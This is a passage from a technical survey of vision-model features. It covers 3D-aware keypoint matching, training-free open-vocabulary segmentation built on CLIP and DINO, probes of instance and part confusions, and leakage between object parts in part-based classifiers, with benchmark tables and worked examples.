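A dog's left and right legs look alike, but they are in different places on its body. Several methods use this to correct nearest-neighbour matches. Im, Liu and Hong (2026), in *Shape-of-You*, estimate a 3D position for every patch and choose matches that preserve distances within the object. They start with 64 confident matches as anchors. With $D^A$ and $D^B$ the 3D distances within the two objects, the geometric cost of matching patch $i$ to patch $j$ is

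$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{(a,b)} \bigl|\,D^A_{ia} - D^B_{jb}\,\bigr|$$

where the sum runs over the anchor pairs. If a paw is far from the tail in one photograph, its match should be far from the tail in the other. They combine this cost with feature similarity, use the resulting matches to train a small network, and report a PCK of 67.9% on SPair-71k.

Distances alone can't distinguish left from right, because a mirror image preserves all of them. If every left part of a symmetric dog were matched to the corresponding right part and vice versa, the cost would still be low. The method can reject a mixture of correct and swapped matches, but it relies on appearance to get enough anchors on the correct side.

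Jesslen and colleagues avoid this by turning the 3D shapes of all objects in a category to face the same way. Their method, 3D-SC, reconstructs each shape from a single photograph. It proposes matches using features from DINO, Stable Diffusion and the 3D shapes, then rejects matches whose points are too far apart along the surface. It uses the remaining matches to train a small network on top of the image features.

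| Method | SPair-71k | Symmetric and repeated parts | SPair-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.9 | 42.0 | 54.9 |
| DINOv2 with Stable Diffusion | 59.9 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| 3D-SC | 73.0 | 70.8 | 67.3 |

The untrained methods lose 11 to 12 points on symmetric and repeated parts, whereas 3D-SC loses about 2. The trained network receives only image features, so this is further evidence that those features contain information about sides that raw cosine similarity doesn't reveal.

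Most of the improvement over the closest earlier method came from rigid objects, with gains of 10.8 points on buses and 6.9 on cars. Scores for animals stayed the same or fell slightly. The improvement on SPair-U was only 1 point, which Jesslen and colleagues attribute to the new keypoints, many of which lie in the middle of a limb or other part. Their 3D features distinguish one part from another, but not two points on the same leg.

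## Matching patches to words

Vision-language models such as CLIP also let us compare patches with words, because they turn images and texts into vectors of the same length. Researchers use this to label each patch with a class name without training on masks. The task is called zero-shot or open-vocabulary segmentation, and the basic method has four steps:

1. Put each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and compute its text vector.
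2. Compute a feature for each patch and project it into the same space as the text vectors.
3. Give each patch the name with the highest cosine similarity.
4. Enlarge the map of names to the size of the image and compute mIoU against class masks.

With $x_i$ the projected feature of patch $i$ and $t_c$ the text vector of class $c$, the label is

$$\hat{c}_i = \arg\max_{c}\,\cos(x_i, t_c)$$

Every patch comes out with a name, so scoring doesn't require a rule for pairing clusters with classes.

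### The label depends on the other names

In the picture of two dogs on grass, suppose the patches have these similarities with four names.

| Patch | "dog" | "cat" | "grass" | "background" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Grass | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The highest similarity wins, so the result depends on the list of names.

| Names on the list | Eight dog patches | Four grass patches |
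|---|---|---|
| dog | dog | dog |
| dog, cat | dog | dog |
| dog, background | dog | dog |
| dog, grass | dog | grass |
| cat, background | cat | background |

With the words "dog" and "cat", the IoU for dogs is 8/12, or 67%. Replacing "cat" with "grass" raises it to 100%, although none of the similarities has changed. With "cat" and "background", the method outlines both dogs perfectly but labels them "cat".

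Turning the similarities into probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If we multiply them by 100 and apply a softmax over "dog" and "cat", the dog patch gets a 95% probability of being a dog. So does the grass patch, because its two similarities also differ by 0.03. The softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so it can't show that none of the names fits.

A good mIoU therefore shows that the correct name usually ranks above the other names on the list, but not that a patch's similarity to "dog" alone is enough to tell whether it contains a dog.

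A fixed similarity threshold works poorly as a test for whether a class is present. In *Test-time Contrastive Concepts for Open-world Semantic Segmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Wysoczańska, Vobecky and colleagues (2024) examined each patch's highest similarity to any class name in 100 images from VOC and 100 from ADE20K, and found that most values fell between 0.1 and 0.3. They also tried 30 thresholds with one method on VOC, and none did as well as adding the word "background" to the list of class names.

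### Segmenting one concept without a class list

Wysoczańska and colleagues studied what happens when a user names only one thing. To keep every patch from getting that name, they add "contrastive concepts", other names that compete with it. They then discard the patches that match those names better. They compared three ways of choosing them:

- **The word "background" alone.** It is more common in web captions than the names of VOC's classes, and it accompanies very varied images. But those images may include the thing the user wants, such as a tree.
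- **Words from the same captions.** Using statistics on about 4,000 concepts, they select those that appear in more than 1% of the captions that mention the query. They remove abstract words and words too similar to the query. For "boat", this can add "water".
- **Suggestions from a language model.** They ask Mixtral, an open language model, for objects that might surround the query, excluding its synonyms and parts.

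The last two lists also include "background".

Their measure, IoU-single, computes the mask IoU for each class in an image separately and averages the results. In the example above, segmenting "dog" against "background" gives an IoU of 67%, and segmenting "grass" against "background" gives 100%, so IoU-single is 83%. Adding "grass" as a contrastive concept for "dog" raises IoU-single to 100%.

The table shows IoU-single on ADE20K for three methods. MaskCLIP uses CLIP without further training, CLIP-DINOiser adjusts CLIP's features using DINO's, and CAT-Seg learned from masks. The last column uses the dataset's full list of 150 classes, which a user would not normally have.

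| Method | "background" | Language model | Captions | Full class list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP | 20.2 | 23.5 | 25.2 | 29.8 |
| CLIP-DINOiser | 28.9 | 29.7 | 31.6 | 35.5 |
| CAT-Seg | 25.7 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 46.8 |

Changing only the competing names moves CAT-Seg's score by 21 points. When "background" is the only competing name, CAT-Seg does worse than CLIP-DINOiser, but with any of the other lists it does much better. The list of names can therefore also affect how two models compare.

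The dataset's own list of classes doesn't always give the best score. On VOC, MaskCLIP scored 47.1 with the dataset's classes, 52.2 with the language model's suggestions and 53.4 with words from captions. VOC has only 20 classes, all of them objects, so its list has no name for grass or water.

Generated lists can also be flawed. The language model listed "blanket" as a contrast for "bed", although a blanket usually covers the bed. Neither method listed "floor" as a contrast for "rug".

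A more basic limit of IoU-single is that it tests only classes that the masks show to be in the image. It never tests for a cat in a picture of dogs, where the correct answer is an empty mask. The results therefore measure how well a method outlines a concept that is present, but not whether it correctly returns nothing when the concept is absent. Cuttano and colleagues included absent objects when they tested INSID3, and the same could be done here by testing absent classes and counting the empty masks.

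### Why CLIP's patch features are a poor match for places

CLIP was trained to match captions to whole images, so the caption "two dogs on a lawn" has to match the photograph, but nothing requires the dog patches to match "dog" or the grass patches to match "lawn". Attention can carry information about the dogs into the grass patches without increasing the training loss.

*ProxyCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP's unmodified patch features averaged an mIoU of only 11.7 over eight benchmarks. The large version of CLIP did even worse, at 5.2.

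In *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Zhou, Jiang and Zhu examined the problem layer by layer in CLIP, using 1,000 images from each of four datasets. At each layer before the last, they measured how well cosine similarity identified pairs of patches from the same class and how often a patch's feature matched the correct class name. They passed the features from these earlier layers through a simplified version of the last layer before comparing them with text.

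Performance at telling whether two patches share a class rose through the early layers, then fell sharply over the last two layers measured in the base model and the last seven in the large one. Accuracy at naming patches kept rising, but gained little in those late layers. The two tasks therefore have different best layers.

Part of the decline seems to come from a few abnormal patch features that receive attention from almost every other patch, which makes the other features more alike. Most of the activity in these abnormal features is in a few of their numbers. Zhou and colleagues detect them with the Hoyer score, where $D$ is the length of the feature $x$:

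$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{D} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{D} - 1}$$

Here $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $x$, and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the vector's ordinary length. The score is 1 if exactly one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same absolute value. Abnormal features from different positions, layers and images had cosine similarities above 0.98, so high similarity between two of them is almost no evidence of what their patches show.

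### Changing CLIP's last layers

The simplest fixes change how CLIP's last attention layer mixes information between patches. *Looking Beyond the Window* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) describes several. MaskCLIP drops the queries and keys, so each patch keeps its own value and receives nothing from the others. Later methods restore some mixing by comparing queries with queries or keys with keys, so each patch draws mainly on similar patches. Some also remove other parts of the last layer that add noise.

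These changes have a large effect. In tests by Lan and colleagues, MaskCLIP raised the base model's average score from 11.7 to 27.9. SCLIP, which combines query-query and key-key comparisons, reached 38.2.

LHT-CLIP, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed from their analysis, also changes earlier layers. It makes three changes, at the level of layers, heads and tokens:

- **Layers.** Each layer adds its result to the feature it receives. In layers 10 and 11 of the base model, LHT-CLIP gives the incoming feature 10% more weight and the layer's additions 10% less.
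- **Heads.** It averages the outputs of the 10 attention heads, out of 144, that best identify patches of the same class. It then uses the similarities between these averages to mix the final features.
- **Tokens.** It replaces each feature with a Hoyer score above 0.5 by the average of its normal neighbours.

Applied alone, the three changes raised SCLIP's average on four benchmarks from 27.5 to 28.1, 28.4 and 28.0 respectively. Together they raised it to 29.2. Over all eight benchmarks, LHT-CLIP raised SCLIP's average from 39.1 to 42.4 and that of ResCLIP, a newer method, from 40.6 to 42.8.

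LHT-CLIP trains no weights, but it depends on masks because Zhou and colleagues chose its heads and settings using labelled training images from Pascal Context, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, is the cleanest test of these choices because its photographs come from none of those sources. LHT-CLIP still raised SCLIP's score there from 32.3 to 36.1, so the choices seem to carry over to new images.

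In all these repairs, CLIP provides both the patch-to-patch and the patch-to-word similarities. A good score is therefore evidence for the modified CLIP, but not for the original model's final patch features, which score far lower on the same masks.

### Borrowing DINO's similarities

ProxyCLIP lets a second model decide which patches to mix. Lan and colleagues first tested pairs of patches from COCO-Stuff and found that cosine similarities from DINO and SAM identified pairs of the same class much better than CLIP's attention scores did. They therefore replaced the attention in CLIP's last layer with similarities from the other model. If $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of patches $i$ and $j$ in DINO, and $\bar S$ is its average over the image, then

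$$A_{ij} = 3\,(S_{ij} - 1.2\,\bar S)$$

ProxyCLIP ignores pairs of patches for which $A_{ij}$ is negative, applies a softmax to the rest, and uses the results as weights to average CLIP's values. It then compares the averaged features with the class names. Subtracting a multiple of the average similarity lets the same rule work with different models, even though the median similarity between patches was 0.22 for DINO and 0.57 for SAM.

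In the picture of the two dogs, the average similarity is 0.53, counting each patch's similarity of 1 with itself, so the cut-off is 1.2 × 0.53 ≈ 0.64. The similarity between dog and grass patches is 0.2, which is below the cut-off, but the similarity between patches on different dogs is 0.75, which is above it. A dog patch's new feature therefore combines features from both dogs and none from the grass, with 42% coming from the other dog. This makes the name "dog" more consistent across the picture, but it also makes the two dogs harder to tell apart, which scoring against class masks doesn't penalise.

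In its main result, ProxyCLIP averaged 42.3 with the base version of CLIP and a version of DINO that has 8-pixel patches. Lan and colleagues also tried other models as the source of the similarities, and in that comparison they used a version of DINO with 16-pixel patches.

| Source of patch similarities | Average mIoU |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 41.8 |
| DINO | 41.1 |
| DINOv2 | 41.1 |
| SAM | 40.8 |
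| MAE | 36.7 |

Apart from MAE, the models score within a point of each other, so this test barely separates them. The rule for using the similarities matters much more. With DINO's similarities but neither the subtraction nor the cut-off, ProxyCLIP scored 25.0. A low score could therefore come from a poor rule rather than poor features.

Larger versions of CLIP also help when DINO groups the patches. ProxyCLIP's score rose from 42.3 with the base model to 43.0 with the large one, whereas MaskCLIP's fell from 27.9 to 13.9. This suggests that the large model's patch features contain useful information about names, but that its attention spreads this information to the wrong places.

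ProxyCLIP's score is evidence that DINO's similarities are a good guide to which patches should share a name, and that CLIP can then rank the names. ProxyCLIP never compares DINO's features with words, so its score doesn't measure whether they match.

### Mapping words into DINOv2's features

Talk2DINO makes that comparison directly. Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Talking to DINO*, train a small network to turn CLIP's text vector $t$ into a vector that they can compare with DINOv2's patch features:

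$$\psi(t) = W_b^{\top}\tanh(W_a^{\top}t + b_a) + b_b$$

The matrices $W_a$ and $W_b$ and the vectors $b_a$ and $b_b$ are learned, while CLIP and DINOv2 stay fixed. Training uses images with captions but no masks:

1. For each attention head in DINOv2's last layer, average the patch features, giving more weight to patches that receive more attention from the class token.
2. Choose the head whose average is most similar to the mapped caption.
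3. Adjust the map so that this similarity is high for the correct caption and low for captions of other images.

Talk2DINO segments an image by comparing each DINOv2 patch feature with the mapped class names. It does not use CLIP's image features. The base version averages 43.8 over the eight benchmarks. A linear map does nearly as well as the full one, scoring 85.1 against 87.1 on VOC's 20 classes and 20.1 against 21.1 on ADE20K.

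The choice of vision model matters far more here than in ProxyCLIP. The table shows scores for base-size models. Registers are extra tokens that help keep artefacts out of the patch features.

| Vision model | VOC, 20 classes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | 87.1 | 21.1 |
| DINOv2 without registers | 74.2 | 16.5 |
| CLIP | 55.4 | 3.8 |
| DINO | 27.3 | 4.5 |
| MAE | 9.5 | 1.1 |

DINO guides ProxyCLIP as well as DINOv2 does, but it does very badly in Talk2DINO. This is probably because ProxyCLIP only needs patches of dogs, for example, to be similar within one image, while Talk2DINO compares dogs in all images with the same vector. A good Talk2DINO score is therefore stronger evidence that the features represent a class consistently across photographs. However, Talk2DINO's training also relies on each model's attention heads, so DINO's low score may partly reflect less useful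 heads.

Talk2DINO also shows the difference between ranking names and detecting a concept. It scores 87.1 on VOC when only pixels of the 20 classes count, but 61.5 when it must also reject pixels outside those classes. For the second task, Barsellotti and colleagues use a similarity threshold of 0.55 and adjust the similarities with DINOv2's attention maps. Without this adjustment, the score falls to 59.9.

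### Scores in 2026

CLIP works best on small images, so most of these methods cut larger ones into overlapping windows. Lee and colleagues found that ProxyCLIP often gives different names to neighbouring pixels on either side of a window's edge, even when they belong to the same class. A patch's name therefore depends on the window as well as the class list.

*OV-Stitcher* (Moon, Oh and Ro, 2026) reduces this problem with a method built on the earlier CorrCLIP. The method joins the queries, keys and values from all the windows before DINO's last attention step, so patches in different windows can exchange information. It also uses masks from SAM 2, a newer version of SAM, to limit which patches mix. A language model writes 15 extra descriptions of each class.

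The table compares average mIoU over the eight benchmarks. All the methods use base-size versions of CLIP and, where needed, of DINO or DINOv2.

| Method | What decides which patches mix | What the names are compared with | Average mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CLIP's attention | CLIP's features | 11.7 |
| MaskCLIP | No mixing in the last layer | CLIP's features | 27.9 |
| SCLIP | CLIP's queries and keys, each compared with themselves | CLIP's features | 38.2 |
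| ProxyCLIP | DINO | CLIP's features | 42.3 |
| ResCLIP with LHT-CLIP | CLIP's attention and selected heads | CLIP's features | 42.8 |
| Talk2DINO | DINOv2's own attention | DINOv2's features | 43.8 |
| OV-Stitcher | DINO, within SAM 2's masks | CLIP's features | 50.7 |

Differences of about a point mean little, because the set-ups vary. For example, SCLIP scores 38.2 in one paper and 39.1 in another.

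OV-Stitcher's lead is much larger, but SAM 2 probably accounts for a good deal of it. Once the patches are named, OV-Stitcher gives each SAM 2 mask the most common name inside it. Without this step the average falls to 48.9, and even then SAM 2 still controls the mixing. When Moon and colleagues added the joined windows to ProxyCLIP, which has no SAM 2 masks, the average over six benchmarks rose by only about one point. The score of 50.7 is therefore weak evidence about patch similarities in either CLIP or DINO.

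Moon and colleagues also ran OV-Stitcher with different versions of CLIP and found that higher accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs didn't always lead to better segmentation. The averages below are calculated from their scores on six benchmarks.

| Version of CLIP | Size | ImageNet accuracy | Average mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Base | 70.2% | 44.3 |
| MetaCLIP | Base | 72.1% | 46.2 |
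| DFNCLIP | Base | 76.2% | 45.0 |
| OpenCLIP | Large | 75.3% | 44.8 |
| MetaCLIP | Large | 79.2% | 48.3 |
| DFNCLIP | Large | 81.4% | 45.9 |

The large DFNCLIP is the best classifier, but it segments slightly worse than the base MetaCLIP, whose ImageNet accuracy is 9 points lower. Moon and colleagues suggest that segmentation depends more on spatial detail than classification does. In this test, DINO and SAM 2 did the same grouping for every version of CLIP, so the differences must come from how well CLIP's values match the class names at each location in the image.

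## When instances, classes, parts and wholes are confused

Patch labels are scored against class masks, so a method's score doesn't drop if it treats two dogs as one object. Siméoni and colleagues point this out when they test DINOv3 on labelling pixels by class, which never requires a model to tell apart two objects of the same class. To find out what a model confuses, we have to sort its errors by the kind of patch pair they occur in.

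### Sorting errors by kind of pair

Each kind of confusion needs its own set of pairs and its own error rate.

| Confusion | Pairs to collect | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one object | Two patches on one object, grouped by distance and object size | "Different" |
| Merging objects of one class | Patches on two dogs, compared with patches on a dog and a car | "Same" |
| Merging a part with its whole | A patch on a mug's handle and one on its body | "Same", but only in a test for parts |
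| Merging matching parts | Patches on the heads of two dogs | "Same", but only in a test for individuals |

An overall score can hide a serious weakness if one kind of pair is rare. *Objects as Addresses* reconstructed the ADE20K test of Li and colleagues and found that only 1.0% of its pairs joined two objects of the same class. A probe that wrongly merged all of those pairs would lose only one percentage point of accuracy. On VOC images with a similar mix of pairs, knowing whether two patches share a class is enough to give an AUC of 0.948. The probe's 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large is therefore almost no evidence that it can tell two dogs apart.

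Even separate error rates can mislead, because the groups may differ in more than one way. Suppose a probe wrongly answers "same" for 40% of close pairs on different objects and 10% of distant ones, whatever their class. If 80% of the same-class pairs are close but only 20% of the different-class pairs are, the error rates are

$$0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 10 = 34\% \qquad 0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 10 = 16\%$$

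The 18-point gap comes entirely from distance, although it looks like an effect of class. Comparing close pairs with close pairs, and distant pairs with distant pairs, reduces it to zero. Singal uses this kind of matching throughout.

### Patches far apart on one object

In a single-author preprint, Singal takes up the idea of Li and colleagues' probe and examines when the probe fails. The main experiments use ADE20K and the large versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3.

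To measure the effect of distance, Singal takes pairs of patches on the same object, holds the object's size roughly fixed, and records the probability that the probe classifies them as "same". The table shows the results for layer 6 of DINOv3's 24 layers, with sizes and distances in patches.

| Object size | 0–3 apart | 3–6 | 6–10 | 10–15 | 15–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
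| 32–64 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Over 64 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The probability falls with distance in every row, while object size makes little difference at a given distance. The last column is less reliable for small objects, because an object of 16 patches can contain two patches that far apart only if it is very thin or in several pieces.

Singal fits the fall with an exponential curve:

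$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the patches and $c$ is the level at which the curve flattens out. The curve's height above $c$ starts at $a$ and shrinks to 37% of its value every $\lambda$ patches. On COCO, again with DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted values were $\lambda \approx 5.5$ and $c \approx 0.43$, so the height above $c$ halves every $5.5 \times \ln 2 \approx 3.8$ patches. CLIP gave a similar curve, with $\lambda \approx 7.6$ and $c \approx 0.42$.

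Singal warns that some decay with distance is expected. Features vary smoothly across an image, so nearby patches have similar features whether or not a model represents objects. Singal therefore puts more weight on the floor, the rate at which distant patches on one object still count as the same, and argues that closeness can't explain why it is so high.

The floor is hard to interpret, though, because the curve includes only patches on the same object. A probability of 0.43 would suggest that the probe can tell objects apart if it labelled only 10% of equally distant pairs on different objects "same", but not if it labelled 43% of them that way. An AUC for each distance would show how well the probe separates the two kinds of pairs.

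The training pairs may also contribute to the decay. Singal balances them by label but apparently not by distance. Distant patches usually lie on different objects, so a probe that can read position from the features could learn to give distant pairs lower scores. All three types of probe showed the decay, with drops of 0.19 to 0.44 in DINOv3 and 0.32 to 0.44 in DINOv2. Singal takes this as evidence that the decay comes from the features, not the probe. But if all three were trained on the same kind of pairs, those pairs could have contributed to the decay in each.

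### Large and occluded objects

The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% on objects of more than 64 patches. Singal attributes the drop to distance, since large objects contain more distant pairs, and the small differences between the rows of the table support that explanation. A probe with a high average score may still fail to recognise that patches at opposite ends of a bus belong to the same object.

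Occlusion had little or no effect on the probe's performance once Singal matched the objects on size. Before matching, the probe did 8 to 10 points better on partly hidden objects than on fully visible ones. After matching, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 points in DINOv2.

The explanation for the original difference is less convincing. Singal says that occluded objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and more central. But the probe does worse on large objects, so their larger size should have made occluded objects harder for the probe, not easier. Something else that varies with size may be responsible, and the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

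### Two objects of the same class

Singal measures merging within a class as a gap between two rates:

$$\text{gap} = \Pr(\text{"different"} \mid \text{two classes}) - \Pr(\text{"different"} \mid \text{one class})$$

Both probabilities refer to patches on two different objects, so "different" is always the right answer. At the layer where the effect was largest, the gap between them was 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. It was 12.6 points after matching on distance and 13.1 after matching on size. On COCO it was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches.

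A classifier that used only cosine similarity had much smaller gaps, 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Singal concludes that similar features don't fully explain the merging, since the trained probe shows about twice as much of it.

Cosine similarity can have the smaller gap without being better at separating two dogs. In the invented rates below, it has the smaller gap but is worse at both tasks.

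| Method | Dog and car judged different | Two dogs judged different | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 92% | 79% | 13 points |
| Cosine similarity | 66% | 61% | 5 points |

The paper reports the gaps but not the rates behind them, so it doesn't show which method merges more dogs. In *Objects as Addresses*, raw similarity has an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63 on objects of one class, which suggests that cosine similarity does badly.

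The same problem affects comparisons between layers. In DINOv2, the gap was 6.7 points a quarter of the way through the network, 13.5 halfway, 6.8 at three quarters and 4.0 at the end. The decline after the halfway point seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose probe increasingly merged identical red cars in late layers, but the gap would also shrink if the probe became worse at separating objects of different classes.

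Singal links the gap to the floor of the distance curve, and suggests that distant patches still count as the same because the features contain their class. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from four layers in each model, and the fitted floor is uncertain in some of them. At DINOv2's last layer, $\lambda$ is 15.7 patches, so the curve has barely begun to level off within the measured range. Over that range, a slow fall towards zero looks much like a faster fall towards a higher floor.

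### Scoring one grouping against two kinds of mask

Another way to detect merging is to score the same segments against both instance masks and class masks. *Objects as Addresses* does this on 1,587 COCO images that each contain at least two objects of one class. It clusters DINOv2's patches into segments and finds the segment that best overlaps each true mask. The overlap score is the average IoU of these best matches.

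The study also reports the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of patches belongs together, corrected for chance. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The index covers only patches on objects, so mistakes in the background don't affect it.

| What the method groups | Rand index | Overlap with instances | Overlap with classes |
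|---|---|---|---|
| Final features | 0.264 | 0.253 | 0.381 |
| Final features and patch position | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.308 |
| "Spatial requests" | 0.548 | 0.322 | 0.302 |

A spatial request is the part of a patch's query that steers its attention towards a particular region of the image. The requests come from one attention head in layer 10 of 12, which the study selected using masks from other images.

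Final features fit class masks much better than instance masks, as expected if they put two zebras in one segment. Class masks are larger and easier to overlap, which could explain part of the difference. But spatial requests fit instance masks slightly better than class masks on the same images, so mask size can't be the whole explanation. Adding position to the final features helps less than using the requests, which suggests the requests contain more than each patch's location.

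Another test in the study directly contrasts individuals with parts. The "same" pairs join two different body parts of one person, such as a head and a torso. The "different" pairs join the same two parts on different people, at matched distances. The AUC was 0.651 for raw patch features, 0.856 for queries, and 0.935 for the average position each patch attended to, which is only two numbers. The model therefore has information about which person a patch belongs to, but comparing patch features directly misses most of it.

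### Parts and wholes

Singal's probe grouped a part with the rest of its object, such as a handle with its mug, as often as it grouped two patches elsewhere on the object. This grouping is correct when testing for individual objects but wrong when testing for parts.

Singal concludes that the features don't treat the part as a separate object. But the probe learned from object masks, which normally include the parts, so training rewarded it for grouping parts with their objects. A probe trained on part masks might separate a handle from its mug using the same features. The result shows that the features connect a part to its object, but not that they lack information about parts.

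Different parts of the same object may be hard to tell apart by raw similarity. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) notes that patches within one part are more similar to each other, but that different parts of an object are also very similar. It gives this as the main reason why parts are harder to discover than whole objects. *Fine-Grained Image-Text Correspondence with Cost Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation* (2025) reports a related problem in matching images with words. It finds that CLIP's features match the names of parts less well than the names of objects, and that the signal for a part is biased towards the whole object.

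Some part errors come from the patch grid. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined 26,459 patches on objects and found that 21.9% contained more than one part. They also compared each patch with the average feature of every part, calculated from patches well inside that part. Near a boundary, the best-matching part beat the second-best by a smaller margin. The rank correlation between this margin and the distance to the boundary was 0.36, a clear but moderate effect.

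### Information from the wing in a beak feature

A patch well inside a part can still carry information about other parts. In an artificial example, one patch is on a bird's beak and another is on its wing, and each patch's feature has one number for the beak and one for the wing. In every layer, a patch's new feature is 80% its own previous feature and 20% the other patch's, so each feature also carries information about the other part.

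| Stage | Beak patch | Wing patch | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| After one layer | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.47 |
| After two layers | (0.68, 0.32) | (0.32, 0.68) | 0.77 |

A mask can select the beak patch perfectly, but after two layers the patch's feature also contains information about the wing. The mask selects a position in the grid but doesn't limit which pixels influence the feature there. Real layers also apply learned matrices and keep part of their input, but attention spreads information in the same way.

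This also affects matches between photographs. The features of two beak patches may be similar partly because the birds have similar wings. A mask test would count the match as correct because both patches lie on beaks.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues call this "intra-object leakage" in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026). Metonymy is referring to something by the name of a related thing, such as "the crown" for a monarch. They measure leakage by testing whether a feature from one part of an object can predict the attributes of another part, for example a bird's beak colour from a feature of its wing.

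Their measure, part specificity, compares the right part with the wrong ones. They train a linear classifier on the features of each part $k$ and use it to predict attributes of every part. Let $\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$ be the mean average precision for the attributes of part $g$ when the classifier sees only the features of part $k$. If $K_g^+$ contains the masks that match part $g$ and $K_g^-$ contains the others, then

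$$\mathrm{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k \in K_g^+}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k \;-\; \frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k \in K_g^-}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$$

The final score is the average over all parts. If head features predict beak attributes with a precision of 0.36 and features from the other parts average 0.34, part specificity is only 0.02. The other parts then predict the beak's attributes nearly as well as the head does.

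### Late and early masking

A low score doesn't prove leakage, because a black head may make black wings more likely. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compare two ways of getting a part's features.

With late masking, the model processes the whole image, and the part's feature is the average over the patches inside its mask. With early masking, each part gets its own copy of the class token, and the mask restricts attention in every layer so that this copy and the part's patches can exchange information only with each other. The copy's final value is the part's feature. In the beak and wing example, early masking would leave the beak patch at (1, 0).

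The table shows part specificity for the base version of each model. The bird photographs come from the CUB dataset, with 248 attributes for seven parts. The faces come from CelebA, with 32 attributes for eight parts.

| Model | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
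| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking raises every score, but much more for faces than for birds. The increase ranges from about 4 times for MAE to nearly 15 times for DINOv2 on faces, and from 1.2 times for MAE to 3.7 times for DINOv3 on birds. Aniraj and colleagues suggest that the attributes of a bird's parts are more closely related than, say, a smile and a hat.

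### Could something else explain the difference?

The part masks are one possible source of error. They came from PDiscoFormer, a model that discovers parts without part labels, and Aniraj and colleagues matched them to named parts using marked points or visual inspection. If a "head" mask also covers some of the breast, the head feature can predict breast colour without any leakage through attention. Poor masks mainly make the absolute scores harder to interpret. They don't alone explain why late and early masking score differently, because both use the same masks.

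Attributes are also correlated in both conditions. An isolated head can still reveal the species and therefore the likely colour of the wings. This correlation probably explains much of the low score for birds under early masking, but not the difference between early and late masking.

A more serious problem is that the two methods use different tokens. Late masking averages patch tokens, while early masking uses a copy of the class token, so the comparison changes both the flow of information and the type of feature. Averaging patch tokens in both conditions would separate the two effects.

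Isolating a part also gives the model an unfamiliar input, since its training images were not single beaks or ears. The model may handle these fragments badly and produce less informative features. This could lower the precision for the wrong parts and so raise part specificity, even if little information had leaked into the features before isolation.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, provide evidence without the change of token. They tested classifiers that report how much evidence each part contributes to a decision. On 200 bird photographs, they replaced the pixels of selected parts with a plain colour, blur or noise and measured how the reported evidence changed, while keeping the model and the way of reading its features the same.

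In five existing classifiers, removing all the other parts changed 8% to 52% of the evidence credited to a part, while removing the part itself left 62% to 108% of its evidence. In one classifier, 85.6% remained without the part, but only 20.7% changed without the others, which suggests that much of the evidence was available from both the part and its surroundings. The test therefore shows that the surroundings can replace a missing part, such as a beak, but not that the model doesn't use the part when it is visible.

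Most of these classifiers had training beyond that of the original vision model, which may have increased the leakage. Tomczyk and colleagues also tested a simple part classifier on frozen DINOv2 features. Removing the other parts changed 8.2% of the evidence. When they trained the last layers for classification with full attention, the figure rose to 20.4%. DINOv2 itself therefore has some leakage, but by this measure it has less than a model trained to classify birds.

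Their results also confirm that unfamiliar inputs reduce accuracy. The accuracy of a PDiscoFormer classifier fell from 88.8% to 55.9% when they isolated its parts, but rose to 85.1% after they retrained its last layers on isolated parts. Most of the loss was therefore recoverable without information from other parts. ProtoPNet, another part-based classifier, fell from 82.9% to 42.6% and recovered only to 54.3%.

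### Chest X-rays

Leakage matters more when a doctor relies on the highlighted region. A classifier might highlight a lung while using information from a chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung. Aniraj and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays from CheXpert, using radiologists' outlines of each abnormality.

An abnormality can appear in different places, so part specificity doesn't work here. "Most predictive part overlap" instead measures how often the radiologists' outline overlaps the mask of the discovered part whose features give the highest score for the abnormality.

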